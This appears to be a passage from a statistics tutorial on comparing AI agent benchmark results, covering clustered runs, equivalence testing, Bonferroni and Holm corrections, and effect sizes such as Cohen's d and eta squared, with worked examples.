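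Each engineer's three runs had to be averaged before the test because they share whatever that engineer did to the scaffold, so the 36 run scores are not independent. Manglik and colleagues estimate that differences between engineers account for 86% of the variance within a group. Treating all 36 scores as independent would have raised t from 3.27 to about 5.7. A more precise comparison would have needed more engineers, since extra runs per engineer reduce only the remaining 14% of the variance.

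Manglik and colleagues also fitted a mixed model to the 36 scores, with a separate level for each engineer. It gave the same ratio, 3.27, but the software compared it with a normal distribution and reported p = 0.001. This is a sixteenth of the Welch p-value, and the difference comes entirely from the degrees of freedom. They rely on the Welch result because a normal distribution doesn't account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from only 12 engineers.

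To check the result without assuming normal scores, they ran an exact permutation test. If the choice of report made no difference to anyone, each engineer would have got the same score in either group, and every way of dividing the 12 scores into two groups of six would have been equally likely. There are 924 ways, and 12 of them give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 12/924 = 0.013. The result also remained significant whichever engineer they left out, though only just in the worst case (p = 0.048).

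The second experiment was a new study on a different benchmark, APEX-Agents, which contains long tasks from law, investment banking and management consulting. It had 16 participants in two groups of eight and a two-hour limit. The researchers scored each modified scaffold in a single run over 144 tasks. The Insights Generator group averaged 20.49% and the CC Subagents group 18.40% (t = 2.121, p = 0.053). A permutation test gave p = 0.066.

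With one run per scaffold, run-to-run noise adds to the spread between participants. Welch's test remains valid because it measures that combined spread, but it has less power. The observed gap was also far smaller, at 2.09 points, or about three tasks. A 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from just below zero to about 4.2 points, so the second study doesn't confirm an advantage but gives little reason to doubt one. It is unclear whether either report helped on this benchmark, because the unmodified scaffold scored 19.44% in the single run used for comparison but averaged 21.4% over five runs in another experiment in the paper, which is higher than both groups.

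In both studies, everyone in a group received the same report, so the experiments compare one report with another. Showing that Insights Generator generally writes more useful reports would require testing several reports from each program. Manglik and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When the difference is not significant

The p-value of 0.17 for B and C does not mean that they are equally good. The 95% interval for C's lead over B runs from −1.0 to 5.0 tasks, so the data are compatible with B being slightly better and with C being better by more than the observed difference between A and C. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal for "no effect" and found the phrase in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

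Treating a non-significant difference as equivalence is tempting when a developer wants to show that a cheaper system is just as good, because any difference becomes non-significant if the evaluator makes few enough runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, ruled this out in advance by stating that "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

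An *equivalence test* can show that two systems' expected scores differ by less than a margin the evaluator chose beforehand, though no test can show that they are exactly equal. Unlike in Welch's t-test, the null hypothesis is that the systems differ by at least the margin. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis of one is that C is worse than B by the margin or more, and that of the other is that C is better by the margin or more. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both are rejected.

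Suppose the team decided before the runs that a gap of less than three tasks would not affect its choice. Lakens gives the Welch form of the tests, which subtracts each limit from the observed difference and keeps the same standard error and degrees of freedom:

- Lower limit: t = (2 − (−3)) / 1.366 = 3.66, one-sided p = 0.0015
- Upper limit: t = (2 − 3) / 1.366 = −0.73, one-sided p = 0.24

The first test rules out that C is three or more tasks worse than B, but the second can't rule out that C is three or more tasks better, so the equivalence test fails. The 90% interval for the difference leads to the same conclusion, because it runs from −0.4 to 4.4 tasks and equivalence requires it to lie entirely between −3 and 3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate, one at each end.

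The data therefore show neither a significant difference between B and C nor equivalence within three tasks. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two small groups' heart rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.28) but were not shown to be equivalent within three beats per minute. The correct report in such a case is that the data are inconclusive.

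A difference test and an equivalence test can both be significant on the same data. The 90% interval for B's lead over A runs from 0.8 to 3.2 tasks. With an equivalence margin of four tasks, B would be significantly better than A and also practically equivalent to it.

The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results and base it on the decision the comparison will inform. B and C would have counted as equivalent with a margin of five tasks, and an evaluator who chose the margin after seeing the interval could have declared almost any pair equivalent. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would lead to a change in practice. Agent benchmarks have no agreed margin like that of drug regulators, who require the 90% interval for the ratio between two drugs' average measurements to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

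When no convention sets the margin, evaluators can repeat the test with several margins to show how much the result depends on that choice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight models with a margin of 5 percentage points, then repeated the tests with margins of 3 and 7. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied small simulated societies of language-model agents that divide points among themselves. Chen counted each society as one observation because its members share a history, and required equivalence within one point out of ten before claiming an effect was absent.

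A comparison with only a few runs can pass an equivalence test if the scores hardly vary, but the conclusion may then be very narrow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports results consistent with equivalence within 5% from three runs per condition, but cautions that the runs differed only through small variations on the server, not independent sampling. They show that the same experiment would give nearly the same scores again, but provide little evidence about new tasks. The margin was also as large as the effect the paper treats as meaningful elsewhere, so a difference just below that size could have passed as equivalence.

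An equivalence test needs somewhat more runs than a test for a difference of the same size. By Lakens's formula, showing with 80% power that B and C are equivalent within three tasks would take about 18 runs of each if their expected scores are equal. If C's expected score is two tasks higher, the true difference is only one task from the margin, and the test would need about 116 runs of each.

A team often needs only one of the two tests. If C were cheaper than B, the team would only need to show that C is not worse by three tasks or more, which the ten runs of each system do show (p = 0.0015). This is a *non-inferiority* test, and the evaluator must choose both the test and the margin before seeing the scores.

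## Correcting for several comparisons

The three Welch tests gave p-values of 0.009 for A–B, 0.011 for A–C and 0.17 for B–C. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance of at least one false positive among the three is higher, so the p-values need to be corrected.

### How false positives accumulate

The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. If three tests at the 5% level are independent and all their null hypotheses are true, the chance of no false positive is 0.95³ = 0.857, so the family-wise error rate is about 14%. Comparing every pair of K systems takes K(K − 1)/2 tests. Ten systems therefore need 45 tests, and under the same assumptions the family-wise error rate would be about 90%.

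Pairwise comparisons are not independent, because A's runs appear in both A–B and A–C. A lucky set of runs for A can produce false positives in both comparisons, which concentrates the errors in fewer experiments. For systems with equal variances and many runs, the actual chance of at least one false positive is about 12% with three systems and just over 60% with ten. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a rate of 26% for four models if the six pairwise tests were independent, but about 19% in its simulation.

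### The Bonferroni correction

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With three tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167. Multiplying each p-value by three, capping it at 1, and comparing the result with 0.05 gives the same decisions. The method is named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, although *Etymologia* (2015) notes that it was first attributed to Olive Jean Dunn.

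The correction follows from the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the events that each test gives a false positive, then:

P(E₁ or E₂ or E₃) ≤ P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃)

The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' false-positive rates, because an experiment with two false positives counts once toward the probability and twice toward the sum. If each of the three tests has a false-positive rate of 0.05 / 3, the sum is 0.05, so the probability of at least one false positive is at most 0.05. This holds even if the tests are dependent, because dependence only changes how often false positives occur together, and any such overlap lowers the probability of at least one without changing the sum.

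The guarantee also holds when some of the null hypotheses are false. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) shows that if only m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, the bound becomes m₀ × 0.05 / m, which is still at most 0.05. But each p-value must be valid on its own, so the correction can't repair a test that treats dependent runs as independent.

The Šidák correction is exact for independent tests. Its threshold for three tests is 1 − 0.95^(1/3) = 0.0170. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167 is only slightly stricter, and it is valid under any kind of dependence between the tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which compares correction methods for AI evaluations, recommends Šidák for sets of confidence intervals based on fewer than 100 observations.

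For the invented systems, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-values are 0.026 for A–B, 0.033 for A–C and 0.50 for B–C. B and C are both still significantly better than A, and the comparison between them is still inconclusive.

A common mistake is to correct twice, by multiplying the p-values and also lowering the threshold. Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*. They compared human and LLM contributions to meetings on five measures, so a difference was significant if its raw p-value was below 0.01 or, equivalently, its adjusted p-value was below 0.05. For the density of empathy and hedging terms, the raw p-value was 0.00415 and the adjusted one 0.021. The difference is significant under either rule, but it would not have been if they had compared the adjusted p-value with 0.01. With three tests, correcting twice lowers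 the threshold for raw p-values to 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056, and neither B nor C would then be significantly better than A.

### Holm's step-down method

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni without adding assumptions. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The evaluator stops at the first p-value above its threshold and treats that difference and all remaining ones as non-significant.

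To adjust the p-values, the evaluator multiplies the smallest by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the previous one to match it. This gives 3 × 0.0087 = 0.026 for A–B and 2 × 0.011 = 0.022 for A–C. The A–C value rises to 0.026 because A–C cannot be significant at a level where A–B is not. B–C keeps its original 0.17.

| Pair | Uncorrected p | Bonferroni p | Holm p | Bonferroni 95% interval for the difference |
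|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.2 to 3.8 |
| A–C | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.3 to 7.7 |
| B–C | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −1.8 to 5.8 |

Holm's method never rejects fewer null hypotheses than Bonferroni. Any p-value that passes Bonferroni is at most 0.05 / m, and so are all smaller p-values. Holm's thresholds are all at least 0.05 / m, so these p-values pass Holm too.

The method still controls the family-wise error rate. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% chance that all their p-values are above 0.05 / m₀. When the procedure first reaches a true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones, so at least m₀ hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most 0.05 / m₀. If all the true null hypotheses have p-values above 0.05 / m₀, the procedure therefore stops without rejecting any of them, so the chance of a false positive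 is at most 5%.

The gain in power from using Holm's method instead of Bonferroni depends on how many differences are obvious. In Holm's example with ten tests, four null hypotheses are true, four are badly wrong and two are moderately wrong. The probability of rejecting both moderately wrong ones is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with Holm's method. *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls Holm's method "uniformly better" and suggests that researchers may have neglected it because Holm described it in terms of rejecting hypotheses instead of adjusting p-values.

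Holm's method is now common in research on agents. *MemCo* (2026) applies it to ten comparisons, *AgentRewind* (2026) to twelve and *LMMR* (2026) to 21. The choice of correction can determine whether a result is significant. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) reports p-values for its two main measures, 0.009 for the usefulness of the teams' writing and 0.030 for its clarity. Holm's method adjusts these to 0.018 and 0.030, so both are significant at the 0.05 level, while Bonferroni would have raised the second to 0.060. The clarity result also depends on the test used, since a rank-based test gave p = 0.051 before any correction.

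The confidence intervals in the table use Bonferroni for every pair because Holm's method does not provide narrower ones. Each is a 98.3% interval, so there is at least a 95% chance that all three contain the true differences. Combining corrected p-values with uncorrected intervals can confuse readers. In one comparison in *LMMR*, the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.05 to 1.08 points and excludes zero, but the Holm-adjusted p-value is 0.11.

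The number of resamples limits how small a p-value from resampling can be. *LMMR* uses 4,000 random resamples, so its smallest possible p-value is 1 / 4,001. Multiplying this by 21 gives 0.0052, the adjusted p-value for most of the comparisons. With only 400 resamples, the smallest adjusted p-value would have been 0.052, and no difference could have been significant, however large.

### When another method fits better

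Games–Howell compares all pairs of systems without assuming equal variances. It uses the same standard errors and degrees of freedom as Welch's t-test but takes its p-values from the studentized range distribution, which describes the gap between the highest and lowest of several means. This accounts for the dependence between pairs, so the method is usually slightly more powerful than Bonferroni. For the invented data, the p-values are about 0.02 for A–B and 0.03 for A–C, so the conclusions are the same. The advantage stays small with more systems. For ten systems with many runs each, a gap has to exceed about 3.16 standard errors to be significant, compared with 3.26 under Bonferroni. Games–Howell is a good choice when software offers it and the evaluator wants intervals for every pair, but its error rate can exceed 5% when each system has only a few runs.

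Dunnett's test compares several systems with one control, such as the agent a company already uses. With nine candidates and one control, the evaluator makes nine comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. The original test assumes that all systems have the same variance, which is doubtful for agents. Applying Holm's method to Welch tests against the control avoids that assumption and loses little power. For nine treatments and a control with four observations each, Holm calculated that the strictest threshold for t was 2.71 with his method and 2.54 with Dunnett's. If A were the control and the team did not plan to compare B with C, the Holm-adjusted p-values for A–B and A–C would both be 0.017.

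With dozens or hundreds of tests, an evaluator may accept a few false positives to find more real differences. Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m. All results up to that rank are significant.

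*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg method to all 166 tests in the paper, and 77 remain significant, with p-values up to 0.0228. Bonferroni would have required p-values below 0.0003. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected fraction of false positives among significant results but does not identify them. If 5% of the 77 results were false, there would be about four. That may be acceptable when a team is screening prompt changes and will retest the promising ones, but not when each result supports a separate public claim. The method's guarantee is also less general than Bonferroni's, covering only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses Holm for its preregistered comparisons within a fixed budget and Benjamini–Hochberg for comparisons across models.

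### Which tests form a family

All these methods depend on m, so the evaluator has to decide which set of tests, called a *family*, to correct together. *Adjusting for multiple testing* (2001) says that correction is necessary in confirmatory studies when several results have to be combined into one conclusion or decision. A family should therefore contain all the tests that could lead to the same claim. For example, if a team will announce an improvement when any of five metrics goes up, the tests on all five belong to one family.

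Adding a metric, a benchmark or an ablation (a test with one component removed) can make the family of tests much larger. Comparing A, B and C on cost as well as tasks solved takes six tests instead of three, which raises the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value for A–B on tasks solved from 0.026 to 0.052. With two metrics on four benchmarks, there are 24 tests and it rises to 0.21. Holm's method limits this increase when some of the added comparisons have very small p-values. If all three cost comparisons did in the six-test example, Holm's method would reject those null hypotheses first and then multiply the unadjusted p-value for A–B on tasks solved by three, giving 0.026 again.

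Tests that address separate questions can be corrected in separate families. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the rule that "families group tests by their claims, not by convenience". It corrects its 16 main tests together, which reduces the number of significant results from seven to six. Its 24 ablations form another family because they check the robustness of claims the main tests have already addressed. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly separates 24 main comparisons from four ablations.

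Splitting tests into families weakens control of the overall error rate, because two families with a 5% error rate each can have a combined rate of up to 10%. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) handles this by naming one family as primary and stating that it controls the paper's overall error rate only within that family.

The evaluator should define the families of comparisons before seeing the results. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug study that measured ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a general measure of how well patients function, and Bonferroni correction raised it to 0.07. It would have needed no correction if the researchers had named that measure as their main interest in advance. For agents, an evaluator could name B against A on tasks solved as the main comparison and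 treat everything else as secondary. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers two possible families for a leaderboard, one with every pair of models (45 comparisons for ten models) and one with only neighbours in the ranking (nine comparisons). By the paper's calculation, correcting for 40 comparisons takes about 2.11 times as much data for the same power.

Tests that a team ran but did not report belong in the family too. If a developer tries 20 ineffective prompt changes and tests each one independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect.

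Some decisions need no correction, such as adopting C only if it significantly beats both A and B. A team would wrongly adopt C only if there were a false positive in every comparison where C is not really better. If each test uses the 5% level, the chance of that is at most 5%. Here C fails the requirement because it did not significantly beat B.

### Whether ANOVA has to come first

Many researchers run pairwise tests only after a significant omnibus test. *MemCo* and *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) both do this and then correct the pairwise p-values with Holm's method. Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test such as ANOVA, because their proofs use only the p-values of the pairwise tests. Requiring a significant omnibus test as well can only remove significant pairs, which reduces power.

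ANOVA and pairwise tests can disagree because ANOVA combines the gaps between all the systems, while a pairwise test compares only two. Suppose ten systems each make ten runs and have the same variance. The means of the best and worst systems differ by 1.6 standard deviations, and the other eight means lie exactly halfway between them. ANOVA gives p = 0.19 because the eight tied systems dilute the difference. Comparing the best with the worst gives p = 0.025 even after a Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, so an evaluator who stopped at the ANOVA would miss this difference.

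With three systems, the ANOVA can be significant at the 0.05 level when none of the corrected pairwise tests is. If two systems tie and the third is ahead, an F of 4.0 on 2 and 27 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.03. Each comparison with the leading system has an uncorrected p-value of 0.021, which Bonferroni and Holm both raise to 0.063. The evaluator can then conclude at the 0.05 level that the systems are not all equal, but not which ones differ.

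With exactly three systems, a significant ANOVA does protect uncorrected pairwise tests, provided that the classical assumptions hold. There are only three cases to consider:

- All three expected scores are equal. A false positive requires a significant ANOVA, which happens 5% of the time.
- Two are equal and the third differs. Only one pair has a true null hypothesis, and its test has a 5% error rate.
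- All three differ. No false positive is possible.

This is an instance of closed testing, a general principle that Hommel (1988) also uses to derive Holm's method. An evaluator may reject a hypothesis if tests at the 5% level reject both it and every combination of hypotheses that includes it. For three systems, any two equalities imply the third, so the only combined hypothesis is that all three are equal, which ANOVA tests.

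With four or more systems, requiring a significant ANOVA first no longer keeps the false positive rate of uncorrected pairwise tests under control. Suppose systems A and B perform equally well, as do C and D, but the two pairs are far apart. The large gap will almost always make the ANOVA significant, and the uncorrected tests of A against B and C against D then have about a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive. If nine of ten systems are equal and the tenth is far ahead, that chance is more than 50%.

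Welch's ANOVA gave p = 0.005 for the invented data, so an evaluator could defend using the uncorrected p-values of 0.009 and 0.011, though Welch's tests keep the error rate at 5% only approximately. Holm's method works for any number of systems and is simpler to state in a plan. ANOVA is still useful for claims about all the systems together, or for factorial experiments that separate the effects of models and scaffolds.

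### The dispute over correction

Some researchers reject these corrections. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, argues that the Bonferroni correction tests whether every null hypothesis is true, which researchers rarely care about. Perneger also objects that the correction makes the interpretation of one result depend on the number of other tests, and that it makes researchers miss important differences. Perneger recommends describing which tests were done and why instead. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that science assumes nature follows regular laws, so chance should not be the default explanation for observations, and that researchers should be free to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

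Frane (2019), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that the objection about the universal null hypothesis applies to an omnibus test, not to Bonferroni, which supports a conclusion about each pair and controls errors even when only some null hypotheses are true. If two of 20 independent tests concern real differences, the chance of a false positive among the other 18 is still 60% without correction. To avoid missing real differences, Frane recommends collecting more data instead of accepting more false positives. Frane accepts that the choice of family is partly subjective, but argues that the same is true of sample size and significance level, and that researchers can make all three choices on principle.

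In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) advise against the Bonferroni correction. Their work is the closest in this dispute to agents, because it covers software whose results vary from run to run. They prefer pairwise tests to an omnibus test and want researchers to report every p-value, so that readers can apply a correction themselves. One reason they give against Bonferroni is that a researcher with two p-values of 0.04 might publish only one comparison to avoid the correction. Another is that an engineer has to choose some algorithm anyway, and choosing at random because no difference is significant would waste the available information.

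The argument about decisions is sound. If B and C cost the same and a team must pick one today, C's higher mean is a reason to pick it, whatever the corrected p-value. That choice does not justify a published claim that C is better. Selective publication is a better argument for fixing the family in advance than for dropping the correction, because leaving out unfavourable comparisons misleads readers either way. Arcuri and Briand also recommend at least 1,000 runs of each algorithm where possible. With that much data, a correction seldom changes the result for a difference large enough to matter. Agent evaluators whose budgets allow only ten runs face a harder choice between false positives and missed differences.

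Pawitan and Sjölander take a middle position and argue that the right balance depends on how much harm each type of error would do. A developer looking for ideas to test again can use uncorrected p-values, as long as they report how many tests they ran. A team that publishes a ranking, or replaces a working system because of one, should apply Holm's method to a family of tests it chose beforehand and report the uncorrected p-values beside the adjusted ones.

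## Reporting how large the differences are

After Holm's correction, the A–B and A–C comparisons have the same p-value, 0.026, although C leads A by twice as much as B does. To show the size of a difference, evaluators report an *effect size* beside the p-value. It can be expressed in the benchmark's own units, such as tasks solved, or relative to the spread of the scores. The two kinds of effect size can rank the same differences differently.

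### The difference in tasks solved

The simplest effect size is the difference between two means, reported with its confidence interval. B's mean is 2 tasks higher than A's (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4).

A team can use these figures to choose between A and B. Suppose it handles 10,000 tasks a month, its tasks resemble the benchmark, and B costs $0.05 more per task than A. B would then solve about 200 more tasks a month for an extra $500, or $2.50 per additional task solved. At the ends of the interval, that price would be about $1.50 or $8.30. The team can compare these prices with the value of a solved task. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval covers only run-to-run variation on these 100 tasks.

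The American Psychological Association prefers such unstandardized measures when the units have practical meaning, according to the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*. *Standardized or simple effect size* also favours them for most purposes, because measurement reliability and study design can distort standardized measures.

A raw difference is easy to read, as a medical example shows. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) built a diagnostic system from the language models that had done best at each of three steps. It diagnosed 67.65% of 1,190 patient cases correctly, compared with 77.39% for the best of the other multi-agent systems. The difference was 9.75 percentage points (95% interval 7.11 to 12.38), or about 116 patients. This is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the comparison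 system as the best of 25 on the same cases.

The report should give both means as well as the difference, because the same difference can remove very different shares of the failures. A rise from 50% to 52% removes one failure in 25, while a rise from 96% to 98% removes half the failures.

Some scores have no clear practical value even in their own units. In the flight-delay study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, agents wrote prediction programs scored by AUC. The researchers calculated how two of these programs, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471, would perform for a team that receives a million cases a month, 1% of them positive, and can review only some of them. With 20,000 reviews, the program with the higher AUC would catch more positives (1,351 against 1,287), but with 5,000 reviews it would catch fewer (562 against 603). They therefore advise teams to score candidates on the decision they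 will make instead of converting an AUC gap into money.

### Cohen's d

Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the pooled standard deviation, s_p:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / s_p

s_p = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

When d is 0.5, the two means are half a standard deviation apart. If both systems have the same number of runs, the pooled variance is the plain average of their two variances. For A and B, s_p is √[(1.33 + 3.11) / 2] = 1.49 tasks, so d = 2 / 1.49 = 1.34.

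| Pair | Difference in tasks | Pooled standard deviation | Cohen's d | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| A–C | 4 | 2.91 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| B–C | 2 | 3.06 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

C leads A by four tasks and B leads A by two, but d is almost the same for both leads because C's noisy runs nearly double the pooled standard deviation. For the same reason, d for the two-task gap between B and C is only half that for the two-task gap between A and B.

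*Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) recommends d when the raw units are arbitrary or mean little outside the study. That might apply to a composite score for the quality of an agent's plans, but not to the number of tasks solved. d is also useful for planning because it measures how easily an experiment can detect a difference. In the formula for the number of runs, the difference and the variances appear only as a ratio, so for 80% power at the 5% level it reduces to n = 15.7 / d² runs of each system. A d of 1.34 gives 9 runs, the same as the earlier calculation.

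In small samples, d is too large on average. The pooled standard deviation is in the denominator, and an estimate that is too low raises d by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. Hedges' g corrects for this. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the usual approximation:

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)]

With ten runs of each system, the factor is 0.958, which lowers the d for A–B from 1.34 to 1.28. With three runs of each, it is 0.80, which lowers d by a fifth. The correction does not reduce the uncertainty of the estimate, which is usually the bigger problem. Even with ten runs each, the 95% interval for the A–B d is roughly 0.3 to 2.3, assuming equal variances.

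When the variances differ, the pooled standard deviation describes neither system. Lakens then recommends Glass's Δ, which divides by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control. If A is the system the team already uses, C's lead is 4 / 1.15 = 3.46 of A's standard deviations. Dividing by C's standard deviation instead gives 1.01 for the same four tasks.

The pooled version also depends on how the evaluator divides the runs, because the system with more runs has more weight in the pooled variance. In the earlier example of 25 runs split between A and C, d would be 2.05 with 20 runs of A and 5 of C, but 1.11 with 5 runs of A and 20 of C. Averaging the two variances with equal weight gives 1.38 either way.

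Readers therefore need to know the denominator, and publications often leave it out. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a d of 0.75 from a paired test without stating the denominator. The figure matches the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, a version of d for paired data that can differ greatly from the pooled one. Bedi and colleagues report a Glass's Δ of −1.04 for the diagnostic accuracy of their assembled system, and state that the denominator is the standard deviation across the 25 other multi-agent systems. This Δ shows how the system compares with those others, so it isn't comparable with a d based on repeated runs of two systems.

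### Why small, medium and large do not carry over

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and says using them is justified only when a finding is too new to compare with related ones. An intervention that reliably reduced suicide rates would matter even with a d of 0.1.

For agents, d is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many runs and tasks go into each observation. The standard deviation in a comparison of run scores describes how much one system's score changes when the evaluator repeats the benchmark, whereas in much of psychology it describes how much people differ from one another. Averaging four independent runs into one observation halves the standard deviation and so doubles d. A larger benchmark has a similar effect, because a run over more tasks averages out more of the noise.

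| One observation | Standard deviation, percentage points | d for B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one task | 50 | 0.04 |
| One run over 100 tasks | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| One run over 200 similar tasks | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| Average of four runs over 100 tasks | 0.75 | 2.68 |

B leads A by two percentage points in every row. By Cohen's labels, that lead is below "small" in the first row and well above "large" in the others. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* describes the same pattern in psychology experiments where each participant responds to many items. A 16-unit difference has a d of 0.087 relative to all the variation in single responses, but d changes greatly if the analyst averages the responses first, and it then depends on how many responses go into each average.

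Conde and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their claim that d shows whether a change is "practically meaningful even when the experiment is underpowered". They make this claim in recommending that evaluators who can do only a few runs report d beside the p-value. They ran each security-testing agent three times and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of known vulnerabilities that an agent found with the share of its reports that were correct. Claude Code beat Strix by 16.79 points, with a d of 3.50, and beat PentAGI running on GPT-5.4 by 14.49 points, with a d of 3.75. Ranking the two leads by d would therefore put them in the wrong order.

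In another comparison, PentAGI with Claude Sonnet beat Strix with the same model by 12.35 points (p = 0.058, d = 2.17). Conde and colleagues call this a large effect and warn against dismissing it as noise. A non-significant result from three runs is indeed poor evidence of no difference, but d adds no evidence to the test. With equal numbers of runs, d is the t statistic multiplied by √(2/n), which is 0.82 for three runs of each system. If two systems were equally good and their scores were normally distributed with equal variances, three runs of each would still produce a d beyond 0.8 in either direction 38% of the time. With ten runs of each, the figure would be about 9%.

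The difference in points is more informative. Its 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −0.6 to 25.3 points. A 12-point gain would probably matter to a security team, but the experiment can't rule out either no gain or one twice that size. An evaluator with three runs should report this interval and leave out the label.

Researchers can also compare an effect with others in the same field. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to work out which effect sizes are typical. For agents, such a distribution would be useful only if the studies in it used benchmarks of similar size and averaged the same number of runs. Otherwise it would mix the four rows of the table above.

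### The share of the variance between systems

Cohen's d compares two systems. To describe the differences among all of them, evaluators usually report eta squared (η²), the share of the total sum of squares that lies between systems:

η² = SS_effect / SS_total

For A, B and C, this is 80 / 260 = 0.31. Differences between the systems' means account for 31% of the variation among the thirty run scores, and run-to-run variation accounts for the rest.

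Partial eta squared leaves the other factors in the experiment out of the denominator:

partial η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

A one-way design has no other factors, so the two measures are the same, here 80 / (80 + 180) = 0.31. Lakens suggests that researchers who report the partial version for a one-way ANOVA are either adding an unnecessary subscript or relying too much on their software's output.

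Readers can calculate partial eta squared from a published F statistic and its degrees of freedom:

partial η² = (F × df_effect) / (F × df_effect + df_error)

For the invented systems, this is (6.0 × 2) / (6.0 × 2 + 27) = 0.31. The formula requires the classical F, because Welch's F of 7.68 on 2 and 15.8 degrees of freedom would give 0.49, which is not a share of any sum of squares in the data.

The two measures separate when the design has a second factor. Suppose an evaluator divides another benchmark into easy and hard tasks, makes separate runs of every system on each group, and gets these results:

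| Source | Sum of squares | η² | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 80 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Task group | 400 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Interaction | 20 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Error | 100 | | |
| Total | 600 | | |

The system accounts for 80 / 600 = 13% of all the variation. Its partial eta squared is 80 / 180 = 0.44, because the denominator leaves out the 420 that belong to the task group and the interaction. It would be wrong to write that the choice of system explained 44% of the variance in scores, because partial values aren't shares of a common total. Here they add up to 1.41.

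Eta squared is useful for comparing factors within one experiment, but it depends on what else the evaluator varied. If the hard tasks had been harder, the task group's sum of squares would have been larger, and the system's eta squared would have fallen even if the gaps between systems stayed the same. Partial eta squared avoids this, so it is better for comparing experiments with similar designs. For designs that differ, Lakens describes generalized eta squared, which excludes variation due to other manipulated factors but keeps variation due to individual differences.

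Both measures depend on which systems are compared. If the evaluator added a system D with a mean of 20 and a variance of 6.67 to A, B and C, eta squared would rise from 0.31 to 0.97, even though the gaps between A, B and C would not change. Averaging runs also raises eta squared, as it raises d. If every observation were the average of four runs and the means stayed the same, the within-system sum of squares would fall from 180 to about 45, and eta squared would rise to 0.64.

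Eta squared is too high on average in small samples, because sample means differ by chance even when the systems are equally good. When k systems have the same expected score and N is the total number of runs, the average value of eta squared is (k − 1) / (N − 1). For three systems with ten runs each, this is 2 / 29 = 0.07. With three runs each, it is 2 / 8 = 0.25, so on average the choice of system would appear to explain a quarter of the variance in scores, even though the systems are equally good.

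Omega squared (ω²) subtracts the part of the between-system sum of squares that chance would produce:

ω² = df_effect × (MS_effect − MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

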